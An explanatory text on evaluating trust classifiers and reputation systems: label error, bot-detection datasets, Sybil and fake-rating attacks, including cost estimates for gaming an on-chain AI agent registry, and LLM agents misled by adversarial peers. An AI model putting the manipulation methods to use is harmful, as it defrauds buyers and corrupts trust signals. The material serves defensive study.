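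Testing a classifier's predictive validity requires a different kind of evidence from the labels it was trained on, such as fraud complaints for a classifier trained on ratings. Accuracy on a test set only measures whether the classifier can reproduce the same kind of label for new cases.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that testing convergent validity by comparing a score with measures that nobody has validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it would probably agree with other programs that do the same, even though many crimes lead to no arrest and some people arrested are innocent. Trust scores that all come from the same ratings can likewise agree even when the ratings are wrong.

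An easy way to check discriminant validity is to train a classifier on information that should not be enough to predict the labels. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, tests models that see only an article's metadata or only a few training examples. If such a model scores well, the dataset needs a closer look. A marketplace could train a classifier on only account age and number of sales. If it did almost as well as the full classifier, the labels might mostly reflect how established a seller is. Older accounts might also really be more honest, so the result would justify investigating the labels but would not prove that they are bad.

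### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a classifier is right about a seller's true trustworthiness with probability $p$, and each label is wrong with probability $e$. With two classes, the classifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$a = p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

If a classifier's true accuracy $p$ is 0.9 and the label error rate $e$ is 0.2, its agreement with the labels is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Even a perfect classifier would score only 0.80. Wrong labels also make classifiers look more alike. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.8 would score 0.68, so the gap between the two shrinks from ten points to six.

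A marketplace that knows $e$ can work backwards:

$$p=\frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

With an agreement of 0.74 and an error rate of 0.2, the formula gives 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. But small mistakes in estimating $e$ change the result a lot. If the marketplace assumed that 15% of the labels were wrong, it would get 0.84, and if it assumed 25%, it would get 0.98. At 50% the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

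The formula that corrects measured accuracy for label errors usually fails when the classifier learned from the same kind of labels used to test it. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in a systematic way, such as marking honest newcomers as untrustworthy. The classifier learns this pattern and matches 95% of the labels on new cases. The formula then gives an impossible accuracy of (0.95 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 1.25.

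A more general formula does not assume independence. Let $x$ be the share of cases in which the classifier and the label are both wrong. The classifier is right in the $a-x$ of cases where both are right, and in the $e-x$ where only the label is wrong, so

$$p=a+e-2x$$

In the example, 20% of the labels are wrong and the classifier disagrees with only 5% of all labels, so at least 15% of all labels are errors that it repeats. With $x$ between 0.15 and 0.20, its true accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.85. Agreement above $1-e$ is therefore a sign that the classifier has copied some of the labels' mistakes. In the extreme case, the clustering example, the classifier matched the labels of all six sellers, but half of those labels were wrong, so its true accuracy was 50%.

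If the labels' mistakes are random, a classifier can't predict them on new cases, and the simpler formula works reasonably well. But a classifier can make the same mistakes as labels it wasn't trained on. For example, if the labels come from refunds and the features from ratings, both will be wrong about a seller whose customers don't notice its fraud.

In *LLM4Trust*, Wang and colleagues compared language models with trained networks. They propose that a new platform with few labels could use a language model's answers as substitute labels to start training a smaller, faster classifier. This is sensible for training, but the test labels should come from another source, because the classifier will also have learned the language model's mistakes.

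### When untrustworthy sellers are rare

Suppose 5% of a marketplace's 2,000 sellers are untrustworthy, and a classifier is right about 95% of the sellers in each class.

| | Classifier flags them | Classifier clears them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 untrustworthy sellers | 95 | 5 |
| 1,900 trustworthy sellers | 95 | 1,805 |

If 100 of 2,000 sellers are cheats, a classifier that catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sellers raises 190 alarms. Half of them are false, because there are nineteen honest sellers for every cheat. If only 1% of the sellers were cheats, about 84% of the alarms would be false. For nine in ten alarms to be right when 5% are cheats, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest seller in 180.

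On a test set with equal numbers of honest and dishonest sellers, the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. Such balanced sets are common in trust prediction, but precision on them poorly predicts precision in a market where dishonest sellers are rare.

Wrong labels distort a test more when one class is rare. Suppose there are 100 cheats and 1,900 honest sellers, and 5% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Then 95 cheats and 95 honest sellers are labeled "untrustworthy". A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 cheats and match 95 of the 190 "untrustworthy" labels. Its recall would appear to be 50% even though it caught every cheat, and a researcher could easily reject it.

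### Five kinds of test

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small audited sample | The classifier matches conduct that somebody checked | How many rare cheats it misses |
| Later outcomes | It predicts dealings that came after its training data | Sellers nobody bought from, and faults nobody noticed |
| Another platform | Its patterns are not peculiar to one dataset | Whether both platforms' labels share a flaw |
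| Simulated population | It works if cheats behave as the simulation assumes | Whether real cheats do |
| Value of decisions | Relying on it leaves a particular user better off | Whether other users would benefit |

An audit is the most direct test, and a marketplace can learn a good deal about overall accuracy from a small one. If a classifier is right about 90 of 100 randomly chosen sellers, its true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. But that sample will include only about five cheats, too few to measure recall.

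The marketplace can do better by auditing flagged and cleared sellers separately. In the example above, checking 100 of the 190 flagged sellers would turn up about 50 cheats, which gives a decent estimate of precision. Checking 100 of the 1,810 cleared sellers would most likely turn up none, since only five are cheats. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3%, or 54 missed cheats, so the audit could show only that recall was above about 64%. The marketplace would have to audit many more cleared sellers to narrow that range. Training on the audited cases can also help, as Tadj and colleagues found with label propagation, but the marketplace must keep some of them for testing.

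A time split uses outcomes the platform will get anyway. The marketplace calculates every feature from records up to the end of June, trains on outcomes from before then, and tests on outcomes from July to December. This shows whether the classifier can catch new swindlers, rather than more accounts from those it was trained on. Suppose one swindler opened 40 accounts in the spring. A random split might put 36 of them in the training set and four in the test set, and the classifier would recognize those four by their opening dates.

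Splitting data by time requires dates, which are often missing. *TCHG* (2026), which presents a model for predicting trust between users of review sites, uses three datasets, but only the one from Epinions records when users declared their trust. The paper splits the other two, Ciao and CiaoDVD, at random rather than by invented dates. A time split also can't supply outcomes for sellers that the agent avoided (the selective-label problem), and its labels still miss anything buyers failed to notice.

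A simulation provides true labels for every agent because its designer decides which ones cheat. Tests of the earlier models, from TRAVOS to EigenTrust, relied heavily on simulations. Each team tended to build its own, so researchers in the mid-2000s created a shared one, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) test bed, and held competitions on it from 2006. Its agents play art appraisers who know some periods better than others. Clients pay them to value paintings, and an appraiser can buy opinions from rivals, who may lie, or pay for information about a rival's reputation. Accurate appraisers attract more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

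Ranking agents by money makes it hard to judge their trust models, because an agent with excellent estimates could lose by spending too much on opinions. Later test beds included TREET, which simulated a marketplace of buyers and sellers, and the Alpha Testbed, which let researchers score a model's estimates separately from the decisions an agent bases on them.

Those decisions still matter, because an accurate classifier can be useless or harmful to the person relying on it. In the example with 2,000 sellers, suppose the payoffs are the same as in the ten-seller example, where a good battery is worth 1 and buying costs 0.4. A wholesaler that buys one battery from every seller gains 1,900 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.4 = 1,100. If it buys only from the sellers that the classifier clears, it gains 1,805 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1,081. The wholesaler is slightly worse off with the classifier because refusing 95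 honest sellers costs more than avoiding 95 cheats saves.

A shopper who needs only one battery does benefit from the classifier. The chance of picking a cheat falls from one in 20 to about one in 360, and the shopper loses almost nothing by refusing honest sellers because there are plenty left. The wholesaler would also benefit if each bad battery cost it more than 0.6, for instance because it had to compensate its customers. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences, since it is 95% both for the classifier and for a program that trusts everyone.

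### Twitter bots and the word "earthquake"

Testing classifiers on another dataset has revealed weak labels most clearly in research on bots, which are automated accounts on social networks. Some bots are harmless, but bot detection has the same structure as trust classification. The platforms keep their own findings secret, so outside researchers have to make their own labels.

By the early 2020s, published classifiers had nearly perfect scores on several Twitter datasets. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined these datasets using decision trees with at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a single test reached 98% accuracy, two percentage points below a deep neural network.

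One question that worked was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The accounts labelled human came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had mentioned an earthquake and asked about their situation, so the classifier had learned how the researchers found the human accounts. Fast Company Middle East reported that another question that worked was whether the account had liked more than 16 tweets.

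In TwiBot-20, a newer dataset with a different flaw, a classifier that checked only whether Twitter had verified an account reached 82% accuracy, against 87% for the best published model. The sampling had started from well-known verified users and followed their connections. Every verified account was automatically labelled human, while hired workers judged the others.

Hays and colleagues then trained a random forest on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. With TwiBot-20 left out, the classifier was 80% accurate on accounts from the datasets it had learned from but 52% accurate on TwiBot-20, where always answering "bot" would have scored 56%. Accuracy stayed high on a few other datasets when they were left out, such as cresci-2015 at 87%, but these shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

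*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019) found that some classifiers did worse than chance when tested on another dataset. This suggests that the datasets' labels contradicted each other, as different people had labelled them by different standards.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped build the datasets, replied to the criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They argue that bots in a dataset look alike because one operator often runs a whole group of them, not because the data was collected carelessly. They also argue that nobody can collect a complete sample, because operators hide their bots and researchers don't know how many kinds exist. They point out that imperfect detectors have still helped platforms find and remove harmful accounts.

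The last two points are convincing and also apply to cheating sellers, but the first explains only part of the evidence. The earthquake question picked out the humans, who had no common operator. Hays and colleagues found that a simple decision tree predicted which of six datasets a human account came from with a balanced accuracy of 43%, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of the patterns must therefore come from how researchers collected the accounts.

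More careful labelling helps but has its own difficulties. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) released *TwiBot-22*, a dataset of a million accounts. Five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and the researchers trained seven classifiers on 800 of these accounts. They combined the classifiers' answers with eight hand-written rules, then trained a final model on the result to label all the accounts. On the 200 expert-labelled accounts not used to train the classifiers, the labels matched the experts' 90.5% of the time, compared with a standard of 80% for TwiBot-20.

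The researchers then tested 35 detection methods on these labels. The three most accurate were BotRGCN (79.7%), GAT (79.5%) and GCN (78.4%), all graph neural networks of the types that had helped to make the labels. That may not be why they ranked highest, since graph networks also did well on TwiBot-20, but their errors are very unlikely to be independent of the labels' errors. Assuming the experts were correct, the formula above would put BotRGCN's true accuracy at about 87% if the errors were independent. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 70% to 89%, which is too wide a range to show that BotRGCN beats its rivals.

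Feng and colleagues also trained models on one community within the network and tested them on others. Graph-based methods transferred best on average. But one of them, GAT, was 3.8 points more accurate than an older method called LOBO in the ordinary test and did 2.55 points worse when the community changed. A marketplace that chose GAT for its accuracy might therefore get worse results than with LOBO when it opened in a new country.

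### What recent surveys report about labels

Song and Barber list the datasets available for modelling trust in social networks, but these record very different things. Advogato, PGP, Ciao and Epinions contain statements of trust between users. BlogCatalog, Flickr and YouTube contain friendships, Cora and DBLP contain citations between scientific papers, and cresci-2017 and TwiBot-22 contain bot labels. High scores from "trust models" trained on different datasets would have little in common, since a citation, for example, doesn't show that one scientist would lend another money.

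The list also includes cresci-2017 and midterm-2018. Hays and colleagues had already separated the bots from the humans in each dataset with a single question, so a new method that scores 97% on midterm-2018 has only matched the accuracy of that question.

Song and Barber note the shortage of labelled data and call for trust scores that work across platforms, though they admit that these will be difficult to build. Such scores would require comparable labels on at least two platforms, which the listed datasets mostly lack.

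*Enhancing Trust Management System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning Methods* (Xu, Zhang and Liu, 2025) reports that machine-learning results for networks of self-driving vehicles are sensitive to biased and unbalanced data. It recommends semi-supervised methods when labels are scarce. Its criteria for rating a study "highly effective" are that the study measured accuracy, combined several sources of data and showed an improvement. The criteria don't cover where the labels came from, so a study that scored its classifier against its own clusters could meet them.

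*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, says that social media platforms should provide high-quality datasets with robust true labels, as Hays and colleagues had urged. But access has become harder in some ways. Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023, and Cresci and colleagues say that the programmes platforms have since opened under European law offer much less than before. Researchers therefore keep using old datasets while the accounts in them go out of date. A marketplace can get true labels more easily because it can make its own test purchases.

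## What happens when the judged party tries to look trustworthy?

Testing a marketplace's trust classifier on last year's sellers shows how well it judges people who mostly didn't know which features it used. Once sellers know that a score decides who gets orders, some will work on the score and neglect the service. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, groups such attacks by the part of the system they target. Attacks on a trust classifier usually target a feature.

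### Four attacks and the features they corrupt

| Attack | What the party does | Feature it corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | Abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one | The count of bad outcomes, which goes back to zero |
| Sybil accounts | Secretly runs many identities | Counts of distinct customers or reviewers, and every centrality measure built on them |
| Collusive praise | Agrees with other parties to exchange good ratings | The count of good outcomes and the average rating |
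| Good conduct until the stakes are high | Delivers faithfully on small orders, then cheats on a large one | The success rate, which is accurate but describes a different kind of deal |

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) analyses whitewashing and Sybil feedback, among other threats. A known cheat benefits from whitewashing, or starting again under a new name, whenever strangers score higher. A seller with two good sales and eight bad ones has a beta estimate of 0.25, which rises to 0.5 under a new name.

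A fee for each new identity can remove the gain from cheating and then returning under a new name. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, uses a game in which two honest partners each earn 1 per round, while a player who cheats an honest partner earns 2. If a bad reputation follows the cheat, nobody cooperates with it again and it earns nothing more. Honesty is then worthwhile for anyone who values the next round at least half as much as this one. If new names are free, the cheat can earn 2 every round. For players who care almost as much about the next round as about this one, a fee slightly above 1 cancels the advantage, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

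Collusion is harder to spot than Sybil accounts because the parties are real and may have honest records with everyone else. The fourth attack doesn't need a false record. In the earlier example of postcard sales followed by an expensive painting, 50 small, correctly labeled honest deliveries give a beta estimate of 51/52, or 0.98. A feature such as the value of the largest order delivered would help.

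Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record for each type of work. In their example, one AI agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by experts. For a critical audit of a system that holds $10 million, their scheme ignores the debugging record. The principle is sound, but they haven't tested the scheme.

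### Thirteen invented sales

Suppose a shopper's agent buys only from sellers with a beta estimate of at least 0.8. A seller named Dray has sold ten batteries, six of them good, so its estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. Dray then gets 13 accounts to each report a good purchase that never took place. With 19 good sales and four bad ones now on record, Dray's estimate rises to 20/25, or 0.80, and the agent buys from it.

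In general, a seller with $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes reaches a threshold $\tau$ after $n$ invented good ones, where

$$n \ge \frac{\tau(r+s+2)-(r+1)}{1-\tau}$$

For Dray this gives (9.6 − 7)/0.2 = 13. The invented sales also raise the certainty of the estimate (with an allowed error of 0.1) from 0.51 to 0.80, so an agent that checks how much evidence supports a score would trust this one more. TRAVOS, which gives new witnesses little weight, would rise only to about 0.63.

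A longer honest record doesn't prevent the attack, but it does mean the attacker must invent more sales. With 60 good sales and 40 bad ones, Dray would need to invent 103 good ones. Whether that is a real obstacle depends on how much money or effort each invented sale takes.

### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of network scores can't expose fake accounts, even though nobody of any standing links to them. The result covers symmetric reputation functions. A reputation function takes a network of trust links and returns a score for each member. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the members changes nothing. PageRank and the other centrality measures are symmetric.

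A function is rank-sybilproof if no member can use extra identities to match or overtake someone who previously ranked higher. No symmetric function has this property, except trivial ones that rank everybody equally.

The five traders from the section on centrality show why. Nobody trusts Ben, and his PageRank is 0.03, the lowest in the group. Suppose Ben creates five accounts and links them to each other exactly as the five real traders are linked. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping their names would leave the pattern of links unchanged, so any symmetric function must give the false Dev the same score as the real Dev, who ranked first. With PageRank, each now gets 0.185, so Ben controls an account that ties for first place. The links don't contain the information needed to tell which half is real.

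Loiseau lists a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker may add only one identity. In PageRank, one added identity can raise a member's score considerably. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, consider a member and a partner who link only to each other. PageRank, like EigenTrust, scores members by how often a random walker visits them, but PageRank's walker can jump to any member, usually on 15% of its moves. A walker who reaches this member comes straight back with probability 0.85², or 0.7225. Each arrival then produces 1/(1 − 0.7225), or 3.6, visits on average, although nobody outside the pair has changed their opinion.

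### Measuring from a trusted starting point

To fix this, Hopcroft and Sheldon score a member by the probability that a walk reaches it before the first jump. A member's own links matter only after the walk has reached it, so they can't affect its score, and the pair of accounts gains nothing.

Sybils can still help if each walk starts from a random member. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 accounts to a network of a million, and they all link to the attacker's own account. About one walk in a thousand starts at one of these accounts, which gives the attacker a score of about 0.00085. That is more than a hundred times the average member's score, which is at most 0.0000067 because a walk visits fewer than seven members on average before it jumps.

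The gain disappears if every walk starts from members already known to be honest, or from the agent doing the judging. Such a score is asymmetric because it treats the starting point differently from everyone else. Ben's copy of the network gets nothing, since no link leads into it from the honest half. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proved that when walks start from the judging agent, an attacker who has already withdrawn its trust in others gains nothing by adding Sybils.

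The attacker can still lower other members' scores by withdrawing trust, but only by a limited amount. If the judging agent gives the attacker a score of 0.3, and a third member scores 0.5 when measured from the attacker, the attacker can lower that member's score by at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

A trusted starting point doesn't prevent manipulation by itself. PageRank is still vulnerable to the pair trick when its walk starts from the judging agent, because it counts repeat visits. EigenTrust, whose walker returns to a few pre-trusted peers, has the same weakness.

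Maximum flow gives each trust link a capacity and scores each member by the largest amount that can flow to it from the starting agent. If honest members extend a total of 20 units to accounts that an attacker controls, none of those accounts can score above 20, however many there are and however much they trust each other. Loiseau notes that this caps the value of a score but does not protect the ranking. Suppose the starting agent trusts Gil with 2 units and Hana with 1, and Gil trusts Hana with 2. Hana scores 3 and Gil scores 2. If Gil withdraws his trust in Hana, her score drops to 1 and he overtakes her.

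A more serious gap is that each account's score is calculated separately, so the same 20 units can support a hundred accounts with a score of 20 each. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can profit from the combined score this way, even though no single Sybil scores higher than the attacker did. A marketplace that extends credit to each account by its score would lend against the same 20 units a hundred times.

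Asymmetry also has drawbacks. An honest newcomer scores zero if nobody along the chain has linked to them. Liu, Parkes and Seuken cite earlier work in which PageRank separated good members from bad ones better than maximum flow and shortest paths did when nobody was cheating.

### A public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Almost any account can rate an agent for the price of a transaction fee. The registry blocks only the agent's owner and authorised operators, who can rate it from another account instead.

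In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

To look for coordinated reviewers, they traced funding, since a new account normally needs money for fees before it can write to the ledger. They followed each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on to a root, and flagged reviewers who shared a root. If one account had funded reviewers on two chains, they treated those reviewers as one group. They left out funders that were programs instead of ordinary accounts, because many unrelated users may get funds through the same program.

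| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, Dray's thirteen invented ratings would cost about 72 cents on Ethereum and under 4 cents on Base. Most agents would need fewer, because they have only a handful of ratings. Among ratings that seem to use a scale from 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. The registry also puts almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme value could pull down the average of even the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9.

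Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a record with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times that cost. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the temptation, since 70 cents is a small amount, but it will matter more if agents start to handle larger sums.

### Are the flagged reviewers really Sybils?

The account holders are anonymous, so there is no independent record of who controls which account. The flags are therefore inferred, much like the cluster-derived labels, and their error rate is unknown.

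Some evidence from outside the funding data supports them. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were 70, which is not how independent customers behave. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no address for a registration file when the study ended, so it is hard to see what service their reviewers could have used. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that a single account wrote 65.8% of the feedback on the first 10,000 agents registered there.

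But a shared funder doesn't prove shared control, because an exchange that pays its customers from one ordinary account would look like the root of a large campaign. Shared control doesn't prove dishonesty either, because a company that tests whether agents are online might run twenty accounts. Flagged feedback also wasn't consistently favorable. For agents that also had other feedback, it raised the median score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

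On Base, 770 feedback records cite a payment, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence. They conclude that a claimed payment is no sign of a genuine review, because the registry never checks it. But 669 of the 770 records contain a payment code that matches a real transfer on the ledger. Only 57 of the 770 were not flagged, so at least 612 flagged records match real transfers. Coordinated reviewers may have paid their own agents or cited someone else's payment, or the rule may have flagged paying customers.

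The rule also misses accounts funded by a program. One operator used a program to fund 80 accounts on Base. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score, and all but one then went inactive. The researchers found this group by other means.

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns, which seems the right word. There is strong evidence that most of this feedback is automated and gives buyers no information about service. The percentages are less certain, particularly on BNB Smart Chain, where the group of 20 wrote about three quarters of all feedback and misclassifying it would greatly change the results.

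### Repairs to the registry

Xiong and colleagues propose changes to the standard, which they have not built or tested.

| Weakness | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Ratings under the same heading use different scales | Fix a unit and a range for each heading |
| One extreme value moves the average | Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence |
| Reviewers need not have used the agent | Tie each record to a settled payment or a confirmed task |
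| A record costs almost nothing | Require a deposit that the reviewer can lose in a dispute, or weight records by payments |
| One person can run many accounts | Group reviewers by funder or confirmed identity, and cap each group's influence |
| Empty registrations look like working agents | Apply one standard test of whether an agent is live |

The cap on groups would stop Dray if a single funder was behind the 13 accounts. If their praise counted as one good sale, the estimate would be 8/13, or 0.62. A median would help much less in the registry's current state, because it resists false ratings only while they are a minority. An agent with two honest scores of 30 has a median of 100 after three false scores of 100. Proof of payment makes each false record more expensive, but someone who pays their own agent gets most of the money back. Deposits need somebody to settle disputes by finding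 out what really happened.

AgentValve limits what a buyer can lose instead of trying to detect Sybils. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) had already pursued the goal of containing damage. In AgentValve, trust starts from a few honest accounts and spreads through links with limited capacity. A payment goes ahead only if enough capacity is free between buyer and seller, and that capacity stays reserved until the buyer reports. Good feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up. All of an attacker's accounts therefore share the same 20 units, which closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues describe.

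A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy the capacity of honest sellers. The protocol limits this damage by making the buyer pay honest sellers first and by capping the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most four links, the buyer can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar it pays to honest sellers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on simulated attacks. Buyers' exposure stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts. Authorising a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is too much for very small purchases but trivial for a $900 camera. The protocol doesn't estimate who is trustworthy, and an honest seller without links to the trusted accounts has to pay to get started.

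### Learning which reviewers to believe

A learned model resists manipulation mainly by estimating how reliable each source is, so the evidence behind those estimates matters a great deal. The Fairness-Goodness Algorithm, which predicts ratings between users, estimates raters' reliability from agreement. It gives each seller a "goodness" $g$, the average of its ratings (on a scale from −1 to +1) after each is multiplied by the rater's "fairness". A rater's fairness is 1 minus half the average gap between their ratings and the goodness of the sellers they rated.

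Lizurej, Michalak and Dziembowski found this method harder to manipulate than many other tools for analysing networks, but it needs honest raters to have rated other sellers as well. If Dray's 23 reviewers have rated nobody else, the calculation gives Dray a goodness of 0.65, because the 19 who praised it, 13 of them fake, outnumber the four who complained. Each fake reviewer gets a fairness of 0.83, and each cheated customer gets 0.17.

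Learning from outcomes avoids this. The weighted majority algorithm, a standard method in learning theory, first gives every reviewer a weight of 1. Before each purchase, the agent follows the verdict with more total weight. Afterwards, it halves the weight of every reviewer who was wrong.

Suppose there are $N$ reviewers and the best of them makes $m$ mistakes. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong verdict, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. It must still be at least $(1/2)^m$, the weight of the best reviewer. Therefore

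$$M \le \frac{m+\log_2 N}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m+\log_2 N)$$

Suppose 999 of 1,000 reviewers are Sybils (fake accounts) and the other is an honest person who makes two mistakes. The agent then makes at most 28 mistakes, however many decisions it faces. If there are a million reviewers and still only one is honest, the limit is 52. The same limits hold if the fake accounts tell the truth for a while before lying, because the proof doesn't depend on when they lie.

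The figures are guarantees, not measurements, and they hold only under conditions that markets seldom meet. The honest reviewer must have an opinion on every seller the agent considers, but most real buyers have tried only a few. The agent must also count every account from the start, because a steady supply of new accounts with full weight would undo what it has learned. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) develops a reputation system with a strong guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions. TRAVOS assesses its witnesses on a similar principle.

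The agent must also find out whether each verdict was right, so it faces the selective-label problem again. If its owner mistakes Arden's refurbished batteries for new ones, the agent will halve the weight of the one reviewer who warned about them.

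## Can language models work out which other agents are reliable?

Researchers can check every judgment a language model makes about other agents, because they can ask questions whose answers they already know. In a typical experiment, several language-model agents answer the same question or negotiate a deal. One agent receives the others' results from earlier rounds and must choose whose answer to use or whose proposal to support.

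The agent can read the record of earlier rounds as text and judge the others itself, or a program can turn the rounds into a score for each agent, as TRAVOS and FIRE do, and show the agent only the scores. Suppose George answered five past questions correctly, while Jack, Mary and Tony got all five wrong. The beta formula gives George 6/7, or 0.86, and the others 1/7, or 0.14, but only after somebody has checked the answers. A language model that reads the text can try to check them itself, and it may also notice something the scores leave out, such as that all five questions were about chemistry.

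### Reading the record

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, first tested whether small models use such a record. Each model had two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. After training, a small Qwen model that could see the peers' reasoning solved 86.5% of a set of maths problems.

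The model mostly judged the arguments it was given rather than learning which peer to trust. When the researchers swapped the peers at test time, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. A model that relied on the record would have done far worse. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages.

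1. The model reads only the past rounds and names the most trustworthy peer.
2. It then gets that verdict, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but not the past rounds, and gives its own answer.

In training, the model earns a reward of 1 in the first stage for naming the right peer and 0 otherwise, and a reward in the second stage for a correct final answer. Separating the stages matters. When the researchers added the reward for naming the peer but kept everything in one stage, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version that showed only the peers' answers, because the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current round instead of from the record.

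The main test used four peers, five past questions and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. In the adversarial version, one language model wrote all the peers' answers, arguing for the correct answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three. The table gives the MMLU-Pro results when the agent could see these arguments.

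| Model | Names the right peer | Correct alone | Correct with peers, no record | Correct with peers and record | Correct when the reliable peer turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 82.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

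Four of the five models named the right peer more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA, the three larger models still scored 85% to 92.5%, but the two Qwen models scored only 40% to 52.5%.

Those rates are impressive because the past rounds don't mark which answers were right. One past question asks for the first day of spring in the United States, and the agent has to know that George's answer, 21 March, is correct. It can identify a reliable peer only if it can grade enough of the past questions. Suppose it answers each of five past questions correctly with probability 0.7 and picks the peer who agrees with it most often. It is sure to pick George if it gets at least three right, which has an 84% chance of happening. (The real chance of picking George is higher, since the agent's mistakes need not all match the same peer.) At 0.55, roughly what Qwen 3-4B scored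 alone on GPQA, the figure falls to 59%, and the model's actual rate was about 50%. Using past answers to find a reliable peer works best when the past questions were easier than the new one.

Better recognition of reliable peers usually came with better answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 90.0% with the record, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen that saw the peers' answers but not the record scored 81.1%. The gains are uncertain because the test sets had only 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so five points on GPQA is two questions. The gains also shrank in a more natural test with four different models as peers. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% alone and at best 86.7% with the record. The researchers suspect that the strong peer, Gemini 3 Flash, had little to add because it comes from the same model family.

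Much of the improvement seems to come from the two-stage method itself, and the effect of training is harder to determine. The larger models were not trained this way. In the adversarial MMLU-Pro test above, training did not change either Qwen model's score with the two-stage method. On GPQA, training raised Qwen 3-4B's score from 57.5% to 70.0%. In the natural version of MMLU-Pro, with only the peers' answers visible, Qwen 3-8B answered ten more of the 90 questions correctly after training, while Qwen 3-4B answered ten fewer correctly.

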